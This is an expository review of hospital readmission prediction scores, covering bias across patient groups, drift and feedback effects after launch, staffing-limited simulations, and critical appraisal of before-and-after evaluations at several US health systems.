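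Another fault is leakage, where information that would not be available in real use gets into the test. It can come from diagnosis codes that clerks finalise after discharge, or from having the same patient in both the training and the test data, which lets a model recognise individuals. Alkayali and colleagues prevented the second problem by keeping all of a patient's discharges in either the training or the test data. Po and colleagues could not do this because their data had no patient identifier. Before publication, they did catch a simpler error in an earlier version of their analysis, which had counted only returns on days 15 to 30 and so put the readmission rate at 9.7% instead of almost 21%.

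A model can pass all these checks and still predict poorly at another hospital. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) applied several scores to 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. One was the patient-level part of the model that CMS uses to measure readmissions. With its published weights, the AUC was 0.66 in Maryland and 0.65 in Florida. When they re-estimated the weights on half of each state's data, the AUC on the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.69. Alkayali and colleagues report a similar AUC (0.781) on the Boston data, but they built a new model there, so the result supports their method without showing how well the Mayo Clinic's own model would perform elsewhere.

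Accuracy also varies within one organisation. The Baltimore score's AUC was 0.81 at a suburban hospital, 0.78 at the academic centre and 0.66 at an inner-city hospital serving mostly poor patients, although its training data came from all three. A score that works for a whole hospital may be useless in one clinic. *Electronic health record-based readmission risk model performance* covers 467 admissions of patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics. Of these admissions, 20% led to an unplanned return. Epic's score at discharge averaged 17.2 for patients who came back and 16.8 for those who did not.

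### Who bears the errors

Until recently nobody had checked the common scores for differences by race. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined the validation studies of LACE, HOSPITAL and two other models and found none that compared Black and White patients. Wang and colleagues then did so. These are their results for LACE in Florida:

| | White patients | Black patients |
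|---|---|---|
| Returned within 30 days | 13.9% | 17.1% |
| Flagged by LACE | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Returning patients whom LACE missed | 71% | 60% |
| Patients who stayed home but were flagged | 12% | 18% |

LACE missed more of the White patients who returned and raised more false alarms among Black patients. In both states, it also raised more false alarms among patients from poorer neighbourhoods and missed more of the patients from other neighbourhoods who returned.

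Whether this is unfair depends on the measure. These rates imply that about 28% of flagged White patients and 31% of flagged Black patients returned, so a flag meant nearly the same risk in both groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* explains that when two groups have different underlying rates, a useful but imperfect score cannot both represent the same risk in each group and have equal error rates across them. A hospital therefore has to choose which measure to prioritize. When the score is used to offer extra help, missing patients who will return usually matters more than making unnecessary phone calls.

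Wang and colleagues warn against taking the error rates at face value, because the readmission record itself may be skewed. The best-known case of this problem, called label bias, comes from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who studied a widely used score that selected patients for extra care. The bias arose because the score used predicted health costs as a stand-in for need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a model could predict cost accurately and still understate how ill Black patients were.

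Readmission is a better stand-in because it is close to the event the hospital wants to prevent, but it misses patients who become seriously ill and don't come back. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 discharged patients, 20 of whom become seriously ill at home. In the first, all 20 return to hospital. In the second, only 14 return, because the other six have no transport, fear the bill or die first. A model trained on these records would put the risk at 20% in the first neighbourhood and 14% in the second. If it flagged one of the six as high risk, that would count as a false positive even though the patient did become seriously ill.

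Many datasets miss readmissions to other hospitals. The Taiwanese, Shanghai and Mayo Clinic studies had no data on returns to hospitals outside their own systems, so they counted patients who went elsewhere as not readmitted. Morgan and colleagues used a regional data exchange to find such returns, and Wang and colleagues used statewide records.

LACE's error appears to run in the opposite direction from the one Obermeyer found. LACE flagged more Black patients than returned, whereas the cost-based score ranked Black patients too low. But Black patients in both states also had more chronic illness and longer stays than White patients, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the "false" alarms were people who needed hospital care and did not get it. Another explanation they offer is that Black patients more often used teaching hospitals, which may prevent more readmissions. Their data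 cannot separate the two explanations, but a study that linked discharges to deaths and later health checks could. Without such a study, a hospital that responded to the higher false-alarm rate by flagging fewer Black patients might be taking help from the people who most need it.

There is little evidence on how accuracy varies with patients' insurance or language. Wang and colleagues put their results by insurer in an appendix and did not examine language, which matters for programmes that depend on a phone conversation. Researchers have studied age and discharge destination more. In Taiwan, the AUC was 0.861 for patients under 65 and 0.751 for older patients. For patients discharged to a care facility it was 0.539, barely better than chance.

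### Why accuracy after launch misleads

A score that predicts well at first will gradually become less accurate as a hospital's treatments, patients and coding habits change. Researchers call this drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes every model as having an expiry date, which is usually not stated.

Drift is hard to recognise. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked LACE+, an extended version of LACE, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. For each month, they divided the number of readmissions by the number the score predicted. The ratio showed no trend for two and a half years, then seemed to fall in the last year. Fewer readmissions than predicted could equally mean that the score was out of date or that the hospital was getting better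 at preventing readmissions.

If a hospital prevents readmissions among the patients it flags, the score's positive predictive value, sensitivity and AUC all fall. For example, suppose that a score puts 200 of 1,000 discharged patients at 40% risk and the other 800 at 10%, and that both figures are exactly right. The hospital flags the 200 and gives them extra help.

| | No help | Help prevents 1 in 10 | Help prevents half |
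|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions among 200 flagged | 80 | 72 | 40 |
| Readmissions among 800 unflagged | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 36% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 47% | 33% |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

All three columns use the same score. When help prevents one readmission in ten, the change is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary drift.

Retraining makes the problem worse. If the help prevents half of readmissions, a model retrained on the latest data will put the flagged group's risk at 20%. With a threshold of 25%, the group no longer qualifies for help, so the hospital stops calling them and 40 more patients are readmitted per 1,000 discharges. After the next retraining, the model would rate the group as high-risk again.

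Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, ran simulations of this effect. When the share of patients receiving the intervention rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%, though the model had not changed. They also derive a correction:

true predictive value = observed predictive value − (change in the overall readmission rate caused by the score ÷ share of patients flagged)

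In the example, the programme cut the overall rate from 16% to 12%, a change of −4 points, and the hospital flagged 20% of patients. The formula therefore gives 20% − (−4% ÷ 20%) = 40%, which is the true value. The formula is hard to use in practice because a hospital must already know how many readmissions its programme prevents. An estimate from ordinary records is reliable only if they capture everything that influenced both who got help and who was readmitted. The formula also assumes that the score changes care only for flagged patients.

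A falling AUC can also mean that patients are doing worse, depending on whom the hospital treated before it used the score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the combinations for a simple case with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Suppose the hospital in the example used to call all 1,000 patients, which prevented half of readmissions in both groups, and now uses the score to call only the 200. Readmissions among the other 800 double from 40 to 80, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.58. A hospital that used to call no one would see almost the same fall in AUC, from 0.68 to 0.58, while its readmissions dropped by 40.

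van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after launch has been no use for treatment decisions. Either staff treated patients as they always had, or the changes they made had no effect. For a readmission programme this turns the usual reading upside down. If flagged patients still return at exactly the predicted 40% a year after launch, and nothing else has changed, the calls are not working.

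A score's predictions are self-fulfilling when using the score does harm but its accuracy holds up or improves. This happens most easily when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies an artificial-lung machine to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. Excluded patients then die more often because they cannot have the machine, and the prediction appears correct even after the technology has improved enough to save some of them.

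Readmission programmes do the opposite and give more help to high-risk patients, so the help itself would have to raise readmissions. This is possible, because a case manager who hears about a new symptom every week may send patients back to hospital who would have recovered at home. If this raised the flagged group's readmissions from 80 to 100, the positive predictive value would rise from 40% to 50% and the AUC from 0.68 to 0.72, and the score would appear to improve in the monthly report.

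## Simulations of limited staff, timing and compliance

A correct flag does not help if the patient has already gone home or the nurse has no time left that day. AUC and other accuracy measures are calculated as if someone could act on every prediction. To see how much staffing and timing matter, researchers replay past admissions in a simulation where a clinician works fixed hours and follows the score.

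### Eight patients a day

*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) replayed 19,331 surgical admissions to UCLA's Ronald Reagan Medical Center from 2017 and 2018. Of these, 969 (5%) led to a readmission through the emergency department within 30 days.

The team compared four scores. HOSPITAL and LACE need the length of stay, so clinicians can use them only on the day of discharge. The other two are logistic regression models that the team had built from earlier admissions, one with laboratory results and one without. Both give a prediction from the day surgery ends.

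The simulated clinician works one, two or five days a week and sees up to eight patients a day. On each working day, the program lists the patients whose score is available, removes those already seen, ranks the rest by predicted risk and assigns the top eight. Patients who go home before reaching the top eight get no visit. The program then counts how many of the visited patients were later readmitted. Mišić and colleagues call these "readmissions anticipated" and assume that the visits prevent 10% of them.

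| Readmissions anticipated | AUC | Monday only | Monday and Wednesday | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with lab results | 0.85 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| Model without lab results | 0.73 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| LACE | 0.74 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.72 | 86 | 173 | 437 |

With every score, the clinician sees roughly 850 patients when working only Mondays, 1,700 when working two days a week and 4,200 when working five. On the Monday schedule, 30% of the patients chosen by the lab model were later readmitted, compared with 10% of those chosen by HOSPITAL. If the intervention prevented 10% of these readmissions, using the lab model would prevent about 26 and using HOSPITAL about 9.

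### What an early score is worth

The model without lab results is no more accurate than LACE, but a clinician using it on Mondays anticipates 155 readmissions, compared with 91 using LACE, because its scores are available sooner. The clinician can choose among all the surgical patients still recovering in the hospital. LACE limits the choice to patients going home that Monday, including some at low risk, so the clinician never sees those who leave on Tuesday.

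If discharges were spread evenly over the week, only about 138 of the 969 patients who returned would have left on a Monday. Even a perfect score calculated on the day of discharge could not have identified more of them than that, so it would have done worse than a mediocre score available earlier.

Net benefit doesn't reflect this advantage either. At a break-even risk of 10%, it is about 0.5% for LACE, HOSPITAL and the model without lab results. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for a "realized net benefit" that accounts for limited capacity, such as three free intensive-care beds.

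The UCLA result depends on the assumption that a visit soon after surgery works as well as one on the day of discharge. A patient still drowsy from painkillers may not remember much of the advice. If early visits were less than about 59% as effective as discharge-day visits, LACE would prevent more readmissions than the early model without lab results.

An early score is also less useful if the help takes several days to deliver. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) simulated a different programme at Stanford Hospital, in which a prediction of death within a year prompts staff to discuss a patient's wishes for future care. These discussions often involve relatives and can take days to arrange, but 57% of stays lasted three days or less. The programme achieved about 75% of its best-case benefit when discussions took two days on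 average to complete, and 62.5% when they took four.

Jung and colleagues then combined three limits: staff could hold three discussions a day, each took two days on average to complete, and 10% of suitable patients were ruled out for non-medical reasons, such as having declined before. The benefit fell to about 66% of the best case. Completing half of the missed discussions after discharge raised it to 76%. This follow-up helped more than adding one inpatient discussion a day, whatever the starting capacity. A readmission programme that has to find a pharmacist or social worker before the patient leaves could face the same choice between adding inpatient capacity and following up after discharge.

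The Stanford simulation probably understates the harm from limited capacity. Its daily limit applied only to patients suitable for the discussion, so false positives never took any places.

### What more staff can make up for

A clinician who sees patients only on Mondays anticipates three times as many readmissions with the lab model as with HOSPITAL. With visits five days a week, the clinician anticipates only about one and a half times as many. On that schedule the clinician sees more than a fifth of all patients, and the extra visits partly make up for poor ranking. If the clinician saw every patient, all four scores would give the same result.

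This narrowing is only relative. The lab model's lead over HOSPITAL grows from 172 patients when the clinician works one day a week to 250 at two days, and is still 235 at five. A hospital with plenty of staff can therefore gain a lot from a more accurate score. The advantage of having a score earlier shrinks, from 64 readmissions on the Monday schedule to 46 on the five-day one, because fewer patients go home on a day when the clinician is away.

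Mišić and colleagues also estimated costs, allowing an hour for each patient at $75 an hour, plus 25% for a full-time clinician's benefits. Over the whole simulation, the programme with the lab model saves $302,000 on the Monday schedule, $469,000 on two days a week and $524,000 on five. With HOSPITAL, it saves $53,000, $106,000 and $181,000 on the same schedules.

For the lab model, most of the saving comes from the first two days. Going from two days to five adds about 2,500 patients and prevents 25 more readmissions, or one per 100 visits, compared with one per 40 or so on the two-day schedule. The extra three days cost about $309,000 and break even only if the visits prevent at least 8.5% of readmissions, while the Monday schedule breaks even at about 2%. If the visits prevented 5%, those guided by HOSPITAL or LACE would cost more than they saved on all three schedules.

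The simulated clinician sees the eight patients at highest risk, rather than every patient above a fixed risk threshold. With a threshold, the clinician would have spare time on quiet days while patients just below it went without help. On busy days, more patients would be above the threshold than the clinician could see, and someone would still have to choose among them.

### When flags outnumber places

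Real staff follow the score less closely than the UCLA clinician does. They ignore some flags and help some patients whom the score did not flag. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, built a mathematical model that includes both behaviours, which they call noisy compliance. Each person has some chance of requesting a service without a flag, and a higher chance with one. If there are more requests than places, staff fill the places at random, which works much like first come, first served.

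In a readmission programme, a request could be a referral to a case manager. Doctors refer some unflagged patients on their own judgement. Some flagged patients decline help, and for others nobody follows up the flag.

Chan and colleagues give an example with 100 people and 20 places. The chance of a request is 10% without a flag and 60% with one. Risk is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the score ranks everyone perfectly. The first three columns of the table below follow their example, with an added case in which everyone is flagged. The last two, also added, show how many of the people served would be readmitted without help.

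| Share flagged | Requests from unflagged | Requests from flagged | Reached, places filled at random | Reached, highest risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 8 | 12 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 7 | 18 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| 40% | 6 | 24 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 10.0 | 16.7 |

Flagging 10% leaves five places empty. Flagging 20% fills every place exactly, but eight go to unflagged people, whose average risk is only 40%. With random selection, flagging 30% is slightly better because the extra flags go to people with an average risk of 75%, whose requests displace some of those from unflagged people.

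Beyond that point, the newly flagged people have lower risks and start to take places from those at higher risk. If the hospital flags everyone, 60 people compete for 20 places. Each has a one-in-three chance whatever their risk, so the score has no effect on who gets help.

Taking requests in order of risk removes the penalty for flagging too many people. In this example, the order matters much more than whether the hospital flags 20%, 30% or 40%. But staff can rank requests only if they can see the scores and compare several requests before filling a place. That is hard when referrals arrive through the day and patients are waiting to leave.

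### A threshold that moves with staffing

From this model, Chan and colleagues derive a rule for setting the threshold, which requires two calculations. The first finds the share of people to flag so that requests just fill the places:

share to flag = (places ÷ people − chance of a request without a flag) ÷ increase in that chance from a flag

With 20 places, the first calculation gives a share of (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.50, or 20%. The second finds the share that gives the highest average risk among people making requests, regardless of the number of places. In the example, that share is about 29%. The hospital should flag the larger share.

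With 40 places, the hospital should flag 60% of people, because it needs that many flags to fill them. With 10 places, requests from unflagged people would be enough to fill them, but the hospital should still flag 29% so that people at higher risk get more of the places. If a programme accepts only flagged patients, the hospital only needs to flag enough people to fill its places.

Hospitals often choose a threshold for its sensitivity or specificity and keep it when staffing changes. Chan and colleagues tested such fixed thresholds on records of 85,160 hospital stays at NewYork-Presbyterian, using scores that predict sepsis rather than readmission. In their simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients and can check 10 to 100 of them per shift.

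Thresholds that always flagged the top 20% or 40% reached up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than the rule did. The hospital would need about two-thirds more staff capacity to make up a loss that large. In an invented population, the loss reached 50%. These are the worst cases, and at some staffing levels a fixed threshold reaches as many cases as the rule.

Chan and colleagues also report losses of up to 50% in the sepsis data when there are few staff and they prioritise high scores. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that flagging everyone can be the best policy under full prioritisation.

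The 10% and 60% chances of a check in the sepsis simulation came from consulting a clinician at the hospital, not from measuring what staff did. The rule is also based on much the same model of staff behaviour as the simulation, which favours the rule. A hospital whose staff behave differently might gain much less.

### Why the higher AUC can lose

AUC gives equal weight to every possible threshold, but a hospital with few staff will use only a narrow range of them. In the sepsis simulation, Epic's model had an AUC of 0.826 and a model that Chan and colleagues trained had 0.806. Despite its lower AUC, the second model was better at identifying the small group at highest risk. When the physician assistant could check only 10 to 30 of the 200 patients, it found 13% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 23% more.

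Chan and colleagues propose an "operational AUC" that covers only the thresholds a hospital would use at its expected staffing levels. At the low staffing levels, it was 0.39 for their own model and 0.34 for Epic's, so it correctly ranked their model higher. To calculate it, a hospital needs to know how its capacity varies and how often staff act with and without a flag. A readmission programme that has 50 places per 1,000 discharges and fills them strictly in order of risk can use a simpler check, comparing how many of the patients who returned were in each score's top 5%.

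### Using readmission risk to decide who goes home

The discharge model by Liu and colleagues uses predictions to time discharges, weighing readmissions against crowding, rather than to assign extra follow-up. An error in this model can send a patient home too soon, whereas a patient whose risk is underestimated in a follow-up programme misses extra help but still gets usual care.

The model also ranks patients by how much a longer stay would lower their risk, not by the risk itself.

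Liu and colleagues study a "discharge-up-to" policy, which sets a target for the number of patients who stay. If the target is 30 and the ward has 36 patients, the six with least to gain from staying go home. If it has 29, only patients who have reached the maximum stay have to leave. They compare this with a policy that discharges patients as soon as their predicted risk falls below a fixed threshold, however full the ward is.

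The paper's main contribution concerns retraining the hospital's model on the results of these decisions. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that one group's risk falls below the threshold on day three. The fixed-threshold policy sends the whole group home that day, so the hospital never sees how those patients would have done after five days. Retraining cannot provide this information, because the new data include no stays longer than three days for that group.

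Under the discharge-up-to policy, similar patients leave after different lengths of stay, depending on how busy the ward is. Liu and colleagues prove that, if arrivals vary randomly, every type of patient has some chance of leaving on each possible day. If the model's equation has the right form, the retrained model's estimates therefore approach the true risks as data accumulate, however wrong they were at first. This could fail if the same number of patients arrived every day, because one group might always leave on the same day.

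They also ran simulations based on records from a hospital in Indiana, starting with a model they had deliberately built to underestimate Black patients' risk and retraining it every 60 days. After 50 rounds, the typical error in predicted risk was 0.095 (9.5 percentage points), compared with 0.121 for the fixed threshold and 0.123 for a threshold that adjusted to crowding. The abstract reports a 24% to 25% reduction.

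The policy cut total costs by about a third or more when readmissions had a low cost relative to crowding. It did no better than the alternatives when readmissions had a very high cost, because the best choice was then to keep nearly everyone for the maximum eight days. Predictions improved for both Black and White patients, but the gap in error between the two groups did not shrink.

The simulation was a favourable test, because the equation that generated the "true" risks had the same form as the model being trained. The simulation also estimated the effect of an extra day in hospital from past stays, in which doctors had decided who stayed longer. That estimate could be wrong if doctors kept sicker patients in for reasons missing from the records.

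### The assumed effect

Simulations of this kind cannot show that the help works, because they take the effect of the help as an input. UCLA had no dedicated readmission clinician and had not yet tried the programme on patients when Mišić and colleagues published their results. They consider their assumed 10% reduction cautious because an earlier meta-analysis found an average reduction of 18%, but those trials covered many different patients and kinds of help. Their simulation also assumes that a visit never causes a readmission.

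*Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) simulates a care-management programme with 100 places for 1,000 patients. The researchers had too little data on deaths among enrolled patients to model their risk separately, so they scaled the predictions of the model for unenrolled patients to represent the programme's effect.

If the intervention works equally well for all patients, its effectiveness does not change which score leads to the most prevented readmissions. Lowering the effectiveness in the UCLA simulation from 10% to 5% would halve the number prevented with every score. The ranking could change if the intervention worked less well for higher-risk patients. Suppose that, on the Monday schedule, it prevented 10% of readmissions among the patients chosen by HOSPITAL but only 3% among the higher-risk patients chosen by the lab model. Using HOSPITAL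 would then prevent 8.6 readmissions and using the lab model would prevent 7.7, even though the lab model has a much higher AUC.

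## Before-and-after studies of scores in live use

Simulations have to assume a programme's effect, but a hospital running the programme can try to measure it, usually by comparing readmissions before and after the launch. Readmissions also change for other reasons, so the reliability of such a study depends on how well it estimates what would have happened without the programme. The quality of these estimates varies greatly across four American programmes.

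| Programme | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente Northern California, 21 hospitals | 2.5 percentage points fewer readmissions among flagged patients | Unflagged patients, before and after launch |
| Mayo Clinic, La Crosse | 11.4% to 8.1%, all patients | Three other Mayo hospitals |
| Zuckerberg San Francisco General | 27.9% to 23.9%, heart-failure patients | Five other safety-net hospitals |
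| Corewell Health, west Michigan | 7% against 23%, high-risk patients | High-risk patients outside the programme |

### Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals

Kaiser's Transitions Program, in which case managers phone patients with a predicted risk of 25% or more, has the strongest evaluation. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,539,285 admissions from June 2010 to December 2018. After the launch, Kaiser assigned 80,424 of 411,507 discharges (19.5%) to the programme.

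Their main method was difference-in-differences, which uses the change in an untreated group to estimate what would have happened to the treated group without treatment. Kaiser had retrospectively calculated scores for patients who left hospital before the launch, so the team knew which of them the programme would have enrolled. Suppose the readmission rate for patients above the threshold fell from 27% to 25% after the launch, while the rate for those below it rose from 9% to 9.5%. If both rates would otherwise have changed by the same number of percentage points, the high-risk patients' rate would have risen to 27.5%, so the programme lowered it by 2.5 percentage points.

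The real estimate was also 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 2.0 to 3.1. This equals one readmission prevented for every 40 patients assigned. Figures that Marafino and colleagues published in 2020 from the same records imply that about 27% of patients above the threshold returned, so the programme seems to have prevented just under one in ten of their readmissions.

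The result depends on the assumption that, without the programme, readmission rates would have changed by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If something unrelated had cut everyone's readmissions by a tenth, the rate would have fallen by 2.7 points among high-risk patients and by only 0.9 among the rest. The method would then have wrongly attributed the 1.8-point difference to the programme. Marafino and colleagues also estimated the effect on the odds of readmission, where a proportional fall across both groups mostly cancels out. A fall of a tenth would have produced an odds ratio of about 0.97, and they found 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93).

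The staggered launch also helps rule out other explanations for a drop in readmissions. The hospitals joined one after another, but a mild flu season would have lowered readmissions at all 21 at about the same time, including those that had not yet started.

Regression discontinuity, a separate check, uses only patients close to the 25% threshold. Patients scored at 24% and 26% are much alike, but only the patient at 26% qualifies for the calls, so the programme probably caused any sudden drop in readmissions just above the threshold. The drop was 2.7 points (2.2 to 3.2). The method fails if staff can push a patient's score over the threshold, but that is difficult when the record system calculates the score automatically. Doctors could also refer patients themselves, according to Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted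 hospital patients*. If they referred patients just below the threshold, the drop would understate the programme's effect.

The results for deaths are less clear. Across all flagged patients, the odds of dying within 30 days did not change (odds ratio 1.00, 0.95 to 1.04). Near the threshold, deaths fell by 0.7 percentage points (0.0 to 1.4). If both estimates were exactly right, deaths must have risen among patients further above the threshold, but chance is a simpler explanation for the difference. The 2020 paper had cited an early estimate of 300 fewer deaths a year. Applying the 0.7-point drop to all roughly 40,000 patients flagged each year would give nearly that number, but the overall result does not support applying it that widely.

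Case managers reached only 35.7% of assigned patients on the first attempt. If only those patients had benefited, their risk would have fallen by 7 percentage points, or about a quarter, which is a large effect for a few phone calls. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research reports an average of 5.8 recorded contacts per patient, so staff may have reached many of the others later. Part of the benefit may also have come from steps that did not need a successful call, such as the bedside visit or the referral to the patient's own doctor, which 89% had.

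Transitions also replaced a variety of older follow-up programmes, so some high-risk patients in the "before" years were already getting help. The estimate therefore compares a standardised programme with that mixture. Kaiser is also the patients' insurer and paid for the study. The study does not show that the score chose better patients than nurses would have, because no Kaiser hospital ran the same programme with patients chosen another way. Kaiser has since randomised lower-risk patients to the programme or usual care.

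### La Crosse, where the figures do not add up

Mayo Clinic tried a commercial model at its 142-bed hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, from November 2018 to April 2019. The vendor, Jvion, had trained the model on patients from other hospitals and adjusted it with two years of local data. Each morning staff received a report on every high-risk patient. They put a purple dot beside each patient's name on the ward whiteboard and discussed the case at the daily meeting. The tool also suggested measures from a list of 26, such as a referral to a dietician, though staff found many suggestions generic.

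Readmissions fell to 8.1%, from 11.4% in the same six months a year earlier. At three other Mayo hospitals in the region, they fell from 9.3% to 8.8%. Subtracting that 0.5-point fall leaves a reduction of 2.8 points, or one readmission prevented for every 36 admissions. The evaluators calculated one for every 30, using the full 3.3-point fall.

A 2.8-point fall would be a remarkable effect, because it means preventing a quarter of all readmissions. Before staff began acting on the score, its sensitivity was 65%, its specificity 89% and its positive predictive value 43%. Flagged patients therefore accounted for 65% of readmissions, and if the gains came from them, the help must have prevented nearly four in ten of their readmissions. Kaiser's programme, which included a month of phone calls, prevented about one in ten.

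The evaluators also reported results separately for flagged and unflagged patients, and these do not fit the overall figure.

| | Year before | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients readmitted | 43% | 34% |
| Unflagged patients readmitted | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| All patients readmitted, as reported | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| Share flagged that would make the rates agree | 17% | 7% |

The tool flagged 611 of 2,460 hospital stays during the pilot, or about 25%, not 7%. At a readmission rate of 34%, those 611 stays would have led to 208 readmissions. But a hospital-wide rate of 8.1% means only 199 readmissions across all 2,460 stays, fewer than in the flagged group alone. Including the unflagged patients brings the overall rate to 13.0%, higher than the year before.

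The evaluators offer no explanation, and none of the obvious ones fits well. The 611 may include everyone flagged on any day of a stay, while the 34% covers only patients still flagged at discharge. In that case the share flagged at discharge would have dropped from 17% to 7% in a year, which is odd for a tool set to flag the top fifth. The subgroup rates may include planned returns, which the overall rate leaves out, but the definition would then have had to change between the two years, because the previous year's rates are consistent with each other and with the model's reported accuracy. A mistake in one of the published numbers is just as likely.

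The fall from 43% to 34% among flagged patients would be weak evidence even if the totals agreed. If the tool flagged 17% of patients in the first year and 25% in the second, the second year's group included many people at lower risk. If about 14% of these extra patients were readmitted, the group's readmission rate would have dropped to 34% even if the tool prevented no readmissions.

Readmissions also seem to have been falling before the tool arrived. The rate was 11.4% from November 2017 to April 2018 but 10.8% from November 2017 to August 2018. If patient numbers were similar each month, the rate for May to August was about 9.9%. Some of this fall may be seasonal. The significance test also treated the half-point fall at the other hospitals as exactly known, which makes the result look more certain than it is. And because only one hospital used the tool, anything else that changed in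 La Crosse that winter could have contributed to the result.

### San Francisco's heart-failure programme

Zuckerberg San Francisco General is a safety-net hospital, meaning it treats people whether or not they can pay. Heart failure accounted for more than 40% of its unplanned readmissions, and missing its readmission targets put $1.2 million of funding at risk each year. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025) describes the hospital's response.

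Staff tested a heart-failure care checklist on paper, then built it into the Epic record system. The checklist prompts doctors to clear excess fluid before discharge, prescribe the recommended drugs and arrange follow-up within seven days. It can also trigger a referral to addiction specialists for patients who use methamphetamine. Epic's readmission model prompts doctors to mark clinic referrals as high priority. A specialist Heart Team meets monthly to plan care for the patients with the highest predicted risk. The team used to depend on word of mouth to find patients.

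Readmissions after a heart-failure stay fell from 27.9% to 23.9%. Before the programme, the odds of readmission were 58% higher than at five other Californian safety-net hospitals. Afterwards, they fell by 9% a year relative to those hospitals (interval 2% to 16%). In 2018, Black patients with heart failure had 49% higher odds of readmission than other patients, but by 2022 the difference had disappeared. Readmissions among Black patients also fell faster than among Black patients at the other hospitals, so a statewide trend does not explain the change.

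Patients died at a rate 18% lower than in the three years before the programme (hazard ratio 0.82). The interval runs from 1% to 32%, so the true improvement could be very small. The team had no death records from the other hospitals to compare with. In Healthcare Innovation's *Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net* (2025), Lucas Zier, the cardiologist who led the work, nevertheless described a significant fall in mortality relative to those hospitals. Doctors also began prescribing SGLT2 inhibitors, a new class of heart-failure drugs, during these years, which could have reduced deaths with or without the programme.

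The hospital kept $7.2 million by meeting its targets every year from 2018 to 2023, and developing the tool cost $1 million. But Zier told Healthcare Innovation that the hospital installed Epic only in 2019, so at least the first $1.2 million cannot be due to Epic's model. The $1 million also excludes the salaries of the Heart Team and everyone else who provided the care, so the comparison does not show what the programme cost per readmission avoided.

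#### How specific was the model?

The hospital's team reported an AUC of 0.72, a sensitivity of 79.7% and a positive predictive value of 21.3%. They described the model as having high specificity but low predictive value, a combination that is common when readmission is rare. Readers can check the claim of high specificity by calculating specificity from the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and the overall readmission rate.

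| Overall readmission rate | Implied specificity |
|---|---|
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 15% | 48% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 23.9% | 8% |
| 27.9% | Impossible |

The model's specificity could have been 90% only if about 3% of patients were readmitted. The AUC also suggests a lower specificity. A score with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would normally have an AUC of at least 0.85, but this model's AUC was 0.72, which limits specificity to about 64% at the same sensitivity. The model therefore had moderate specificity at best and raised many false alarms.

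The figures also cannot apply to the heart-failure patients for whom the hospital used the model. Between 24% and 28% of those patients were readmitted, so a flag with a predictive value of 21% would have been worse than choosing patients at random. The figures probably come from a wider group with a lower readmission rate, and how well the model predicted readmission among heart-failure patients is unknown.

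#### False alarms without extra referrals

These false alarms added no referrals, because every patient admitted with heart failure was already referred to the heart-failure clinic. The flag changed only the patient's place in the queue, so a false positive could delay the appointment of someone who needed it more. At a readmission rate of 15%, a model with these figures would flag 56% of patients, and giving priority to that many would do little for anyone in the queue. The Heart Team's monthly review avoids this problem by starting with the patients at highest risk.

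Staff used the tool for 56% to 75% of heart-failure inpatients. This is high for hospital software; the team reports that staff acted on some pop-up advice in the same record system less than 1% of the time. The team attributes the difference to monthly training and to workshops in which clinicians helped design the tool. In August 2024 the hospital replaced Epic's model with its own, which has 49 inputs, including social factors. The new model has a similar AUC and a higher positive predictive value.

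Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the score, because the hospital introduced it together with the checklist, the faster follow-up, the addiction referrals and the Heart Team, which would all have helped some patients without it. In *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation*, the team acknowledges that it cannot separate these effects. It recommends that other hospitals start with the automated checklist, which is simpler than a predictive model and, in its view, highly effective. To measure the score's contribution, the hospital would have had to give some patients the same interventions but prioritize those patients without using the score.

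### Corewell Health's graduates

Corewell Health started its programme in west Michigan in February 2021. A nurse, a social worker and a community health worker support each patient for 30 days, usually with seven or eight contacts. The score combines Epic's model with points for patients who have no regular doctor, and a nurse confirms or changes each result before other staff see it.

Corewell Health's industry award submission, *Reducing Readmission Risk Through Whole-Person Design* (2024), reports a readmission rate of 7% among high-risk patients in the programme and 23% among those outside it. If the programme had caused that difference, it would have prevented 70% of readmissions, several times what Kaiser achieved.

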